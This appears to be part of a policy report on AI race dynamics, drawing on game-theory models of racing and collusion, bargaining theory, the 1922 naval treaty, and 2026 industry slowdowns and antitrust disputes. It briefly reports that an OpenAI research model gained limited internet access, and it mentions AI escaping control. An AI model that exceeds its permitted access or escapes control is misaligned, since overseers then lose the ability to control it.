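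The model is better evidence about splitting or merging companies than about adding new ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they could pool their existing chips and researchers, as the model assumes. A new developer with its own investors adds resources as well as a competitor, so its overall effect depends on both. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The model's results also support a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

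Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, proposes making developers bear more of the cost of ruin. With enough liability, waiting becomes worthwhile again. But no court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so the liability would have to take effect earlier, for example through compulsory insurance or penalties for unsafe development.

### Two firms that can respond

Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other, whereas real developers can see a rival slow down and then decide what to do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh studied whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention, as several AI executives had recently urged. Their model has only two firms, so it doesn't show what a third would change.

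At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which is the highest capability that people can handle without danger, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this danger until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system already exists.

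A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race, but at only g(α − β) if both keep pace with the safety threshold, so racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth. The firms weigh this gain against the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for them as the changing danger they face in a race.

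| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can sustain pacing, but racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up more, since its rival's growth does not slow. The firm gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that always races only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

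In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If both pace, their future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40 times the current rate of profit. If both race, they are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345 times. Each firm therefore gains about 16 per cent if both pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets only 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real AI companies.

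Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is then enough to rule out permanent racing. But if the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it may never slow down, because safety would take too long to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a delay L, the firm could race in secret and be L(1 − g) ahead by the time the rival noticed. Even if the rival then raced too, it would not close the gap. With the other numbers unchanged, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. When the hazard is above the upper limit, they can sustain it with any delay. When the hazard is in the middle range, firms could therefore benefit from letting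 outside evaluators report on their internal models.

This differs from Armstrong's result that information is dangerous because the two models concern different uses of information. In Armstrong's race, a team learns how close its rival is and can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has sped up and can respond, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up. A monitoring system could have both effects. Publishing exact capability scores might tempt a leader to hurry, but reports on whether each company had kept to an agreed pace would reveal less about who was ahead.

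### More than two firms

A standard calculation from the economics of price-fixing extends the threat of retaliation to any number of competitors. Suppose N equal developers share a benefit of 1 in each period as long as they all show restraint, so each gets 1/N. A developer that cheats takes the whole benefit for one period, after which cooperation ends and nobody gets anything. Let δ be the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. Restraint is then worth (1/N)/(1 − δ) to each developer, and cheating is worth 1. Restraint pays if

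δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

With more competitors, each gets a smaller share by cooperating, but one that cheats still takes everything. Cooperation therefore lasts only if they all care more about the future. For this reason, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors that affect collusion.

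If the others take k periods to notice the cheating, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N. For any given δ, a larger group has to notice sooner.

| Competitors (N) | Lowest δ if the others notice after one period | Longest tolerable delay, compared with two competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 15% |

If two companies could tolerate a year's delay, five would have to discover cheating in under four months.

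The calculation assumes that cheating can be punished later. If one secret training run gave a company a permanent and decisive lead, the threat to stop cooperating would do little to deter cheating, even with only two companies. Racing to punish a cheat also endangers the companies that do it, so the cheat may doubt that they would follow through.

Extra rivals weaken restraint less when a cheat cannot take everything. In a *Cournot market*, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. They make more money if they all hold back, but each is tempted to produce more. If the firms have equal costs, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and cheating ends cooperation for good, then cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.53 with two firms and 0.64 with five. Extra AI developers would therefore weaken restraint most in a race where the winner takes nearly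 everything.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports experiments in which people acted as firms in Cournot markets with two to five firms. Pairs showed some restraint. Groups of three tended to show none, producing the Nash equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never showed collective restraint, and some produced almost as much as firms in a perfectly competitive market.

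Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had participants play a longer game of 1,200 periods. Pairs gradually learned to hold back, as in an earlier study, but no group of four did so permanently. This is the best experimental evidence that restraint becomes harder as the number of competitors grows, and most of the change comes between two and four.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. Overproduction in a Cournot market lowers profits but cannot cause a disaster, so participants had less reason for restraint than AI developers may have. They also usually had to cooperate without communicating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews later studies, most of which also found less restraint in larger groups when participants could not communicate or punish one another. It notes one comparison of two and three firms in which the difference was not significant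 among managers. AI executives can talk to each other in public, and governments can punish companies that break a rule, so five AI developers might show more restraint than five laboratory participants who cannot communicate.

### AI races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize but could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

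The size of this risk had less effect than the researchers expected. They found no significant difference in their planned comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent versions. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

Events during the race mattered more. If the opponent had just made an unsafe move, a player's odds of making one were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests failed, so the patterns need confirming. The setback hurt only the winner, whereas a real AI catastrophe could also hurt those who had been careful, which might make people behave differently.

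Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show how more competitors would affect restraint. But players tended to copy an unsafe opponent, which suggests that adding competitors might weaken restraint. In a larger group, someone is more likely to make the first unsafe move, and others may follow.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models compete in races of up to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players.

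| Players | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Instructions also mattered more than group size. Telling a model to be very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

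These results are weak evidence that the number of competitors doesn't matter. Pham and colleagues changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions along with the number of players. When everyone plays safe in a round, each player earns 0.33 in the three-player game but loses 0.20 in the five-player game. The researchers also had no matching two-player races. It is also unclear whether language models understand such games. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent.

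### A leader with time to spare

If close competition causes the danger, one developer with a long lead might be safer than several equals. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, a team whose lead is at least as large as its enmity takes every precaution and still wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that the United States should stay far enough ahead of China to be able to slow down when safety required it. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

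The two-state model by Roussel and colleagues gives this argument qualified support. The table shows how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state pauses, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The figures assume that the winner takes everything and that capability largely decides who wins. They cover two cases: two equal states, and a leader that would win 90 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

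| A state pauses | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.7 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Suppose both states rate the harm of a catastrophe at 5. If they are equally advanced, they might both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. If one has a long lead, it pauses whatever the other does, and the laggard then does better to pause too. A moratorium is then in both states' interests and does not require them to trust each other.

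But if both put the cost at 2, the lead rules out a joint pause that two equal states could still agree to. The leader would pause, but the laggard would race, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. The risk of catastrophe would then be about 5 per cent, which is lower than the 15 per cent in a full race but higher than in a joint pause. Fernández Domingos and Han's finding about players who fall behind is consistent with the laggard's recklessness here.

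A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner of the race gains less. If the winner's advantage were 30 per cent smaller, equal states could sustain a pause once the loss from a catastrophe exceeded 0.8 instead of 1.6. Roussel's team expects a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more states, but they infer this from Armstrong's model and have not worked it out in their own.

Even a leader that wants to slow down can do so only while its lead lasts. A developer six months ahead can spend roughly six months on safety before its rivals catch up, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits for safety loses its lead because its rival keeps developing until the two are level. Restraint lasts only if both then choose to pace their development.

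A leader with time to slow down may also choose not to. If the danger seems low or profits grow quickly with capability, racing remains the better choice. A government might press its advantage for military reasons. A company or state far ahead of the rest could dominate them even if it kept control of its AI.

Trying to create a lead can also increase enmity. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a policy that raised both the lead and enmity by 50 per cent would leave the risk unchanged. American limits on China's access to chips could raise enmity if they convince Beijing that the United States intends to use AI against it.

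The United States has a substantial lead over China, but using it to slow down for safety is harder than the two-state model implies, because several American companies share the lead and each has competitors close behind. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before a Chinese developer did. Washington could use the national lead for safety only by getting all of these companies to slow down together.

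## Bargaining with more than two parties

The leading developers can all slow down together only if they or their governments strike a deal. Rivals sometimes fail to reach a deal even when each would gain from it, and a third party can make agreement harder.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any share of at least 50, and B will let A have up to 70, since that leaves B with 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

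Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the *bargaining range*. If p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are the damage that fighting would do to A and B as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever fighting does some damage and neither side likes to gamble. If the risk of disaster raised the expected damage from a race to superintelligence to 25 points for each side, the range would be 50 points wide instead of 20.

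Fearon gives three reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. One is *private information*. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating them. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, A will demand at least 70 per cent of the prize and B at least 50, which is more than the whole. Talking may not help, because a weak state would make the same claims as a strong one.

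Governments may also be unable to *commit* themselves. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A developer close to a decisive lead in AI would have the same difficulty reassuring others.

The stakes may also be *indivisible*, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing reason, because governments can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for a prize they cannot split, but the loser might refuse to hand it over. Rivals could likewise share the use and profits of a superintelligence if each trusted the other to keep sharing, even though control of it may look indivisible.

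### Adding a third party

Now suppose A, B and C have to divide the 100, and any two of them can join forces and take all of it. An equal split isn't stable, because A and B get about 67 between them and could take 100. If they take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A then has nothing and can offer C 50 instead of 40, and the bargaining starts again.

No other division does any better. To be safe from every pair, the shares a, b and c would have to satisfy

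a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100 and b + c ≥ 100

Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the shares would have to total at least 150, but there is only 100 to divide.

If a pair can secure only v by excluding the third party, the same sum gives 200 ≥ 3v. A stable division therefore exists only if v is at most two-thirds of the prize, or about 66.7. If v is exactly two-thirds, only the equal split is stable. If v is 60, any division that gives nobody more than 40 is stable, provided no party could get more by acting alone. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the *core*.

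Adding parties changes this limit less than one might expect, and how much some parties can gain by excluding others matters most. If any k of N equal parties can exclude the rest, they must be unable to secure more than k/N of the prize by doing so. With five parties, the most that any three can be able to secure is 60 per cent, and the most for any four is 80 per cent.

Unequal strength can make a settlement possible, though on terms that favour the strongest party. With three parties, no division can satisfy every pair unless the amounts the three pairs could secure on their own add up to no more than 200. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States and China could secure 95 together, the United States and Europe 80, and China and Europe only 25. These total exactly 200, and a division of 75 for the United States, 20 for China and 5 for Europe gives each pair as much as it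 could secure on its own.

An unstable division can last. The parties may keep it because whoever abandons it could be the next one left out. They may also doubt that a new partner would keep its word. In that case, the inability to commit, which can cause a war between two states, protects the third party, as in Wagner's model.

### What exclusion is worth in AI

Two AI companies could try to exclude a third by buying up advanced chips or signing exclusive contracts with cloud providers. The third could still distil their models, hire their researchers and take them to court. The pair would probably struggle to keep most of the benefit unless they got a decisive technical lead.

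Secure nuclear forces protect a country's territory and government, which limits what two states can take from a third. If each of three states values its own territory and government at a third of the prize, no two of them can get more than two-thirds. But nuclear weapons do not protect a country's share of world markets or its influence abroad, which may account for much of the gain from AI.

Excluding a rival can also be dangerous, because the excluded rival may race with fewer precautions. Suppose a pair spends 20 to keep the third party out and then faces a 15 per cent risk that the outsider causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The pair can expect 0.85 × 100 − 20 = 65, just under the limit, so a three-way deal could hold. If the pair thought the risk was only 5 per cent, it would expect 75, and no three-way deal would be stable. A pair that agrees the danger is serious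 therefore has less reason to exclude the third party.

A decisive lead would have the opposite effect. If two states could reach superintelligence by pooling their chips and then dominate everyone else, they could secure nearly the whole prize, though each would still have to worry about what the other would do next.

### When one policy has to suit everyone

A limit on AI is more like a single policy that all parties have to live with than a prize they divide. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) models disputes of this kind among three states. Each state prefers a different policy on a scale, and a state that wins a war imposes its own. All three know one another's strength, aims and costs, and would keep any agreement they made. A neutral mediator proposes the policy most likely to keep the peace. Under these conditions, war sometimes breaks out among three states, though it never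 would between two.

In one of Gallop's examples, three equally strong states want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1. For AI, 0 might mean a halt to frontier training and 1 no limits. If the first state fought the second alone, the resulting policy would be 0.25 on average. The first state's losses from the war would be as bad for it as moving the policy another 0.125 away from 0, so it will accept nothing above 0.375. If the third state fought the first, the resulting policy would be 0.5 on average. The third state's losses would be equivalent to a policy shift of 0.1, so it will accept nothing below 0.4, and no policy satisfies both states.

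Two states always have a bargaining range because both compare an offer with the same war. In this three-state case, a range is not guaranteed, because the first state compares the offer with a war against the second, while the third compares it with a war against the first.

The example still ends in peace, because the third state would join a war between the other two. The first state would then expect an average result of 0.5, so it will accept anything up to 0.625, and policies between 0.4 and 0.625 become possible. But this kind of deterrence fails in another example, where the second state is three times as strong as each of the others and wants a policy of 0.1. There, the third state's threat to join raises the most the first state will accept to only 0.36, and war follows.

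Gallop tried almost 6.9 million combinations of strengths, aims and costs in the model, and about 1.1 per cent led to war. That figure depends on the values he chose, so it is not an estimate of the real-world risk of war. War was more common when the states' aims were further apart and when their strengths were closer to equal. Uncertainty could sometimes prevent war, because a state that overestimated the moderates' strength might accept an offer it would otherwise reject.

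Historically, military disputes with more than two parties have also led to war more often, about 15 per cent of the time compared with 2 per cent for disputes between two. With exactly three parties, the figure was about 10 per cent. This is weak evidence that extra parties cause war, because disputes that are already serious attract more participants.

Gallop also found that three states always have a peaceful option when they are dividing a prize rather than choosing a policy. This result is consistent with the two-thirds limit because each state in his basic model fights for itself, while the limit applies when pairs can agree to share what they take.

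### Matching shares to strength

A deal has to survive changes in the parties' strength. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, asks whether two states are safer when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger. He finds that war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of power, however power is divided between them.

Let p be one state's chance of winning a war and q its present share of the benefits. In Powell's main example, neither state knows how costly the other would find a war, and the probability of war is

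|p − q| − |p − q|²

until the gap reaches 0.5, after which it stays at 25 per cent. A state with half the benefits and a 60 per cent chance of winning creates a 9 per cent risk of war. If its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and its share stays the same, the risk is 21 per cent. The exact numbers depend on what Powell assumes about costs, but the risk is zero whenever strength and benefits match.

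This is a problem for AI because relative strength changes quickly. The American lead over China appeared to widen during 2026, so a division of chips or markets that looked fair in January might have seemed too generous to China by December. Powell's model keeps strength fixed during bargaining, so it doesn't show how to handle such changes. One way would be to review each party's share regularly.

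Powell also leaves out coalitions. With three or more states, a state's chance of winning depends on who would help it, so a new alliance can suddenly make a fair division unfair even if no state has built new weapons.

### Why numbers hinder cooperation

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes three ways in which extra parties make cooperation harder. The simplest is that they make the situation more complex. Two governments had to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, but in July 1914 diplomats first had to work out which governments mattered and what each of them wanted.

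A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell whether others are cheating, or is too weak at home to keep its promises. The same applies to companies. A developer about to run out of money might break an agreement that its richer competitors would keep.

The third difficulty Oye identifies is punishing cheaters. With only two parties, the one that is cheated can retaliate without punishing anyone else. But if one of twenty parties cheats and the rest respond by abandoning the agreement, they also punish everyone who kept it. AI developers that respond to a cheat by racing likewise punish the developers that complied.

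Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane discuss the same problem in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the concluding essay of the collection that Oye introduced. To deter cheating, the parties must be able to identify the cheater, direct punishment at that party, and have enough reason to punish. These conditions are harder to meet in a large group, where members may leave the punishing to someone else.

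Institutions can help with all three. During the Cold War, NATO members and Japan agreed through a committee called CoCom on a list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. The list made clear what counted as a breach, so governments did not have to retaliate over sales that it allowed. An AI institution could similarly define which training runs were forbidden and cut off chips to a developer that broke the rule, instead of letting everyone else race. But governments need to cooperate a good deal to create such an institution.

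*Issue-linkage* means making cooperation on one subject depend on cooperation on another. It gives the parties more to trade and more ways to punish cheating. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. But linking an AI safety agreement to trade also means that a trade dispute could end the agreement.

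Governments can also divide a problem into smaller parts. Oye suggests carrying out a large exchange in stages, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any one stage. Governments can also begin with fewer parties. A smaller group is easier to organise, but its members usually gain less, and outsiders harmed by the arrangement may try to undermine it.

### The smallest sufficient group

Starting with a small group works only if the group is large enough to achieve its purpose. Two countries can open their markets to each other without anyone else, but one outside supplier may be enough to defeat an embargo. A pause in AI development is closer to an embargo, because any developer that keeps going can eventually overtake those that stopped.

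How soon this happens determines how many developers have to take part. Suppose an outsider is D months behind, measured at the frontier's normal rate of progress. It advances at r times that rate, while the group slows to g times that rate. If r is greater than g, the outsider catches up after

D / (r − g)

months. The smallest sufficient group consists of the leaders and every developer that would otherwise catch up before the group had finished its safety work.

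For an outsider eight months behind, the time to catch up is as follows.

| Outsider's speed | If the group pauses | If the group moves at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half the normal speed | 16 months | Never |
| A quarter of the normal speed | 32 months | Never |

A one-year pause would therefore have to include an outsider that moves at normal speed but not one that moves at half speed. Whether an outsider must be included also depends on the size of the gap, and public and private tests of open-weight models give different estimates of it. If the private tests are right and the gap is at least eight months, the leading American developers could pause for six months without the developers of those models. They might not be able to if the public tests are right, because the gap may then be only four months.

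An outsider would probably progress at a different speed once the leaders paused. Having no new models to distil would slow it down, but it might hire researchers from the paused companies. Limits on chips would slow it further, but would also make it less willing to join later, when a longer pause might need its consent.

The calculation assumes that the aim is to stop an outsider from taking the lead. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a system that could help design a deadly pathogen, the group may need to be larger, because an outsider could build such a system without catching up with the leaders.

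With each additional member, the others can tolerate less delay in detecting cheating, which is a good reason not to invite everyone. A limit on chip production might need fewer parties than a limit on training because TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, but such a limit would not affect the chips developers already own.

### Five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful test of these ideas because it limited five competing powers at once. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships, and they agreed with France and Italy to stop.

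The treaty dealt mainly with *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed new ones only as replacements, and none over 35,000 tons (FCDO, 1924). The eventual limit on replacement tonnage was 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Historians usually give the ratios as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although these limits make the last two figures 1.67. A U.S. Navy history rounds the larger fleets to 500,000 and 300,000 tons, which produces 1.75.

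By these limits, the effective number of naval powers was 4.1, compared with 1.95 for the two superpowers' missile launchers in 1972. Rivals can therefore limit their most prized weapons even when there are more than two of them.

The negotiators first had to deal with a possible coalition. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and their combined limit was 840,000 tons, far above the American one. The United States wanted the alliance to end, and the two allies replaced it with a treaty in which they, the United States and France promised to consult one another about disputes in the Pacific. If the alliance had continued, the Americans could hardly have accepted a limit equal to Britain's alone.

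Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that it would accept 60 if it had to, so Japan lost the private information that might have helped its bluff. In return for accepting 60, Japan got an agreement from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat.

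With several parties, one concession led to others. At the Washington Naval Conference, Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, so the Americans finished two battleships of their own and Britain got permission to build two, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). France had asked for 350,000 tons and accepted half that after concessions on cruisers and submarines, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

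The conference also linked issues and used groups of different sizes. Nine countries attended. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes naval disarmament and China's status as the conference's two main subjects. All nine countries signed the treaty on China, five signed the naval treaty, and four signed the treaty on the Pacific. Countries without large navies therefore had no veto over the limits on battleships.

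### Where the competition went

The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but it let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into large carriers. The United States and Japan both did so, and carriers later decided much of the Pacific war. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty set no limit on their number. All five navies built cruisers close to the tonnage limit. The treaty did not provide for inspectors to check the ships' weight, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth.

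A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, even though France and Italy stayed away and only three powers negotiated. The main dispute was between Britain, which wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, and the United States, which preferred fewer large ones. Having fewer parties at the talks did not resolve their disagreement about what to count.

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused, largely because Italy demanded equality with France and France would not grant it. The other three accepted the limits anyway, but added a clause that let them build more if the fleet of a country outside the agreement threatened them. All five agreed not to begin replacing capital ships before 1937, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction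 of Naval Armament*.

Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and the London treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, and by 1934 its government was demanding naval equality, which the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty ended the limits for all five countries if one left, so the limits expired at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement that restricted the size of ships but not their number.

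Powell's theory only partly explains the collapse. Japan was dissatisfied with its share, but that share was already larger than its industrial strength alone would have justified, since American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's by much more than five to three. The naval officer Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, argued for staying in the treaty because it restrained Japan's rivals. Japan's leaders left the treaty because they had larger ambitions in Asia and faced pressure from the navy at home.

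Outsiders had also become more important, so an agreement among the five powers, which had been enough in 1922, no longer was by the mid-1930s. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but in 1922 the peace settlement kept its navy small. By 1935 Germany was rearming, and Britain made a separate agreement that allowed the German navy 35 per cent of British tonnage. The agreement alarmed France, which Britain had not consulted.

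### Ships and AI models

Battleships suited arms control better than AI models do. Foreign observers could count them in harbour, and a country that scrapped one could not easily replace it. Tonnage also remained a reasonable measure of warships for more than a decade, whereas better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips every year, so a compute limit that was strict in 2026 could be loose by 2028.

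Governments also owned the battleships. They had to overcome resistance from their navies, but no shipyard could legally launch a private fleet to rival the national one. An American or Chinese promise to limit AI would also have to bind private companies.

Countries do have one reason for restraint with AI that they did not have with battleships, because an AI system that escapes control might destroy the country that built it, which a country's own battleships were unlikely to do.

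The greatest difference is speed. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and in 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the treaty's limit. The ship entered service in December 1941, so the other powers had seven years from the first warning to respond. A developer that already had its chips and researchers in place might train a stronger model within months of leaving an AI agreement.

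## Agreements among companies, governments and blocs in 2026

Even with five American laboratories and dozens of Chinese ones, negotiations could have just two parties, the US and Chinese governments, but only if each government can hold its own developers to an agreement.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which treats a negotiation between governments as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with foreign leaders at one level, and at the other needs the consent of groups at home that can block the deal, such as a legislature, a ministry or an industry. A country's *win-set* is the set of agreements that would win enough consent at home. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

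Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty with Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979, but he still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to put off its vote, and it never held one. Putnam uses the term *involuntary defection* for a promise that fails because a leader cannot get consent at home. Both sides can still observe an agreement's terms after such a failure, as the two superpowers broadly did with the SALT II limits until 1986.

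Suppose the White House and Beijing want a joint pause in training the strongest AI models. Beijing would accept 3 to 12 months and the White House up to 8, so they could agree on 3 to 8 months. If American developers can block any pause longer than 4 months, by lobbying Congress or going to court, the range shrinks to 3 to 4 months. If they can block any pause longer than 2 months, no deal is possible, even though both leaders want one.

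The number of developers matters most when each has a veto. Suppose the longest pause a developer would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. If k of n developers have to agree, the longest pause they will accept averages

12(n − k + 1)/(n + 1) months

| Whose consent the government needs | Average longest pause |
|---|---|
| A single national developer | 6 months |
| All five developers | 2 months |
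| Four of the five | 4 months |
| Three of the five | 6 months |

A government that needs only a majority of five developers to agree has as much room to bargain as one that needs the agreement of a single developer, and a government that can impose a limit by law needs none of them to agree. The calculation treats the companies' views as independent, but a company would probably accept a longer pause if it knew its competitors had to stop too.

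A foreign deal can also make it easier to win consent at home. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where the American, German and Japanese leaders each promised an economic policy that some of their own officials wanted but had been unable to get adopted. Carter, for instance, promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. AI executives who would like to slow down, but fear that Chinese competitors would not, are in much the same position as those officials.

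### Pacing by announcement

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's development the same month, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". President Trump played down the need to slow, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

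The two companies announced something looser than the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms keep in step with safety research and respond if a rival speeds up. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but it did so because one of its research models had gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart.

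Announcing a slowdown gives a rival some reason to slow down too, but it doesn't let the rival check whether the slowdown is happening. OpenAI later tried to provide a way to measure this by proposing common limits based on perplexity.

### The antitrust dispute

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

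The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Similar behaviour is not enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by customers who had shown only that telephone companies stayed out of one another's territories. Competitors may lobby together for a law that would bind them all. An antitrust case that rests on executives' public remarks therefore looks weak.

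A real pacing agreement would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law because, much like a price-fixing cartel, it would need agreed limits, shared information about unreleased models and some penalty for cheating. Safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices held that the engineers could not excuse a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

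Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would be risky because the leading companies could use safety talks to agree on prices or to write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and customers would find it hard to tell whether these measures were really for safety.

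The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but its letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses. The September suit came from customers, so guidance would not have prevented it. Congress could protect companies from such suits with a narrow law under which officials attend the talks and approve each agreement. The government used a similar arrangement during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Defense Production Act let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision. Even with such a law, the companies would have to satisfy competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere.

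The problem disappears if the government sets the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone.

### What binds American laboratories

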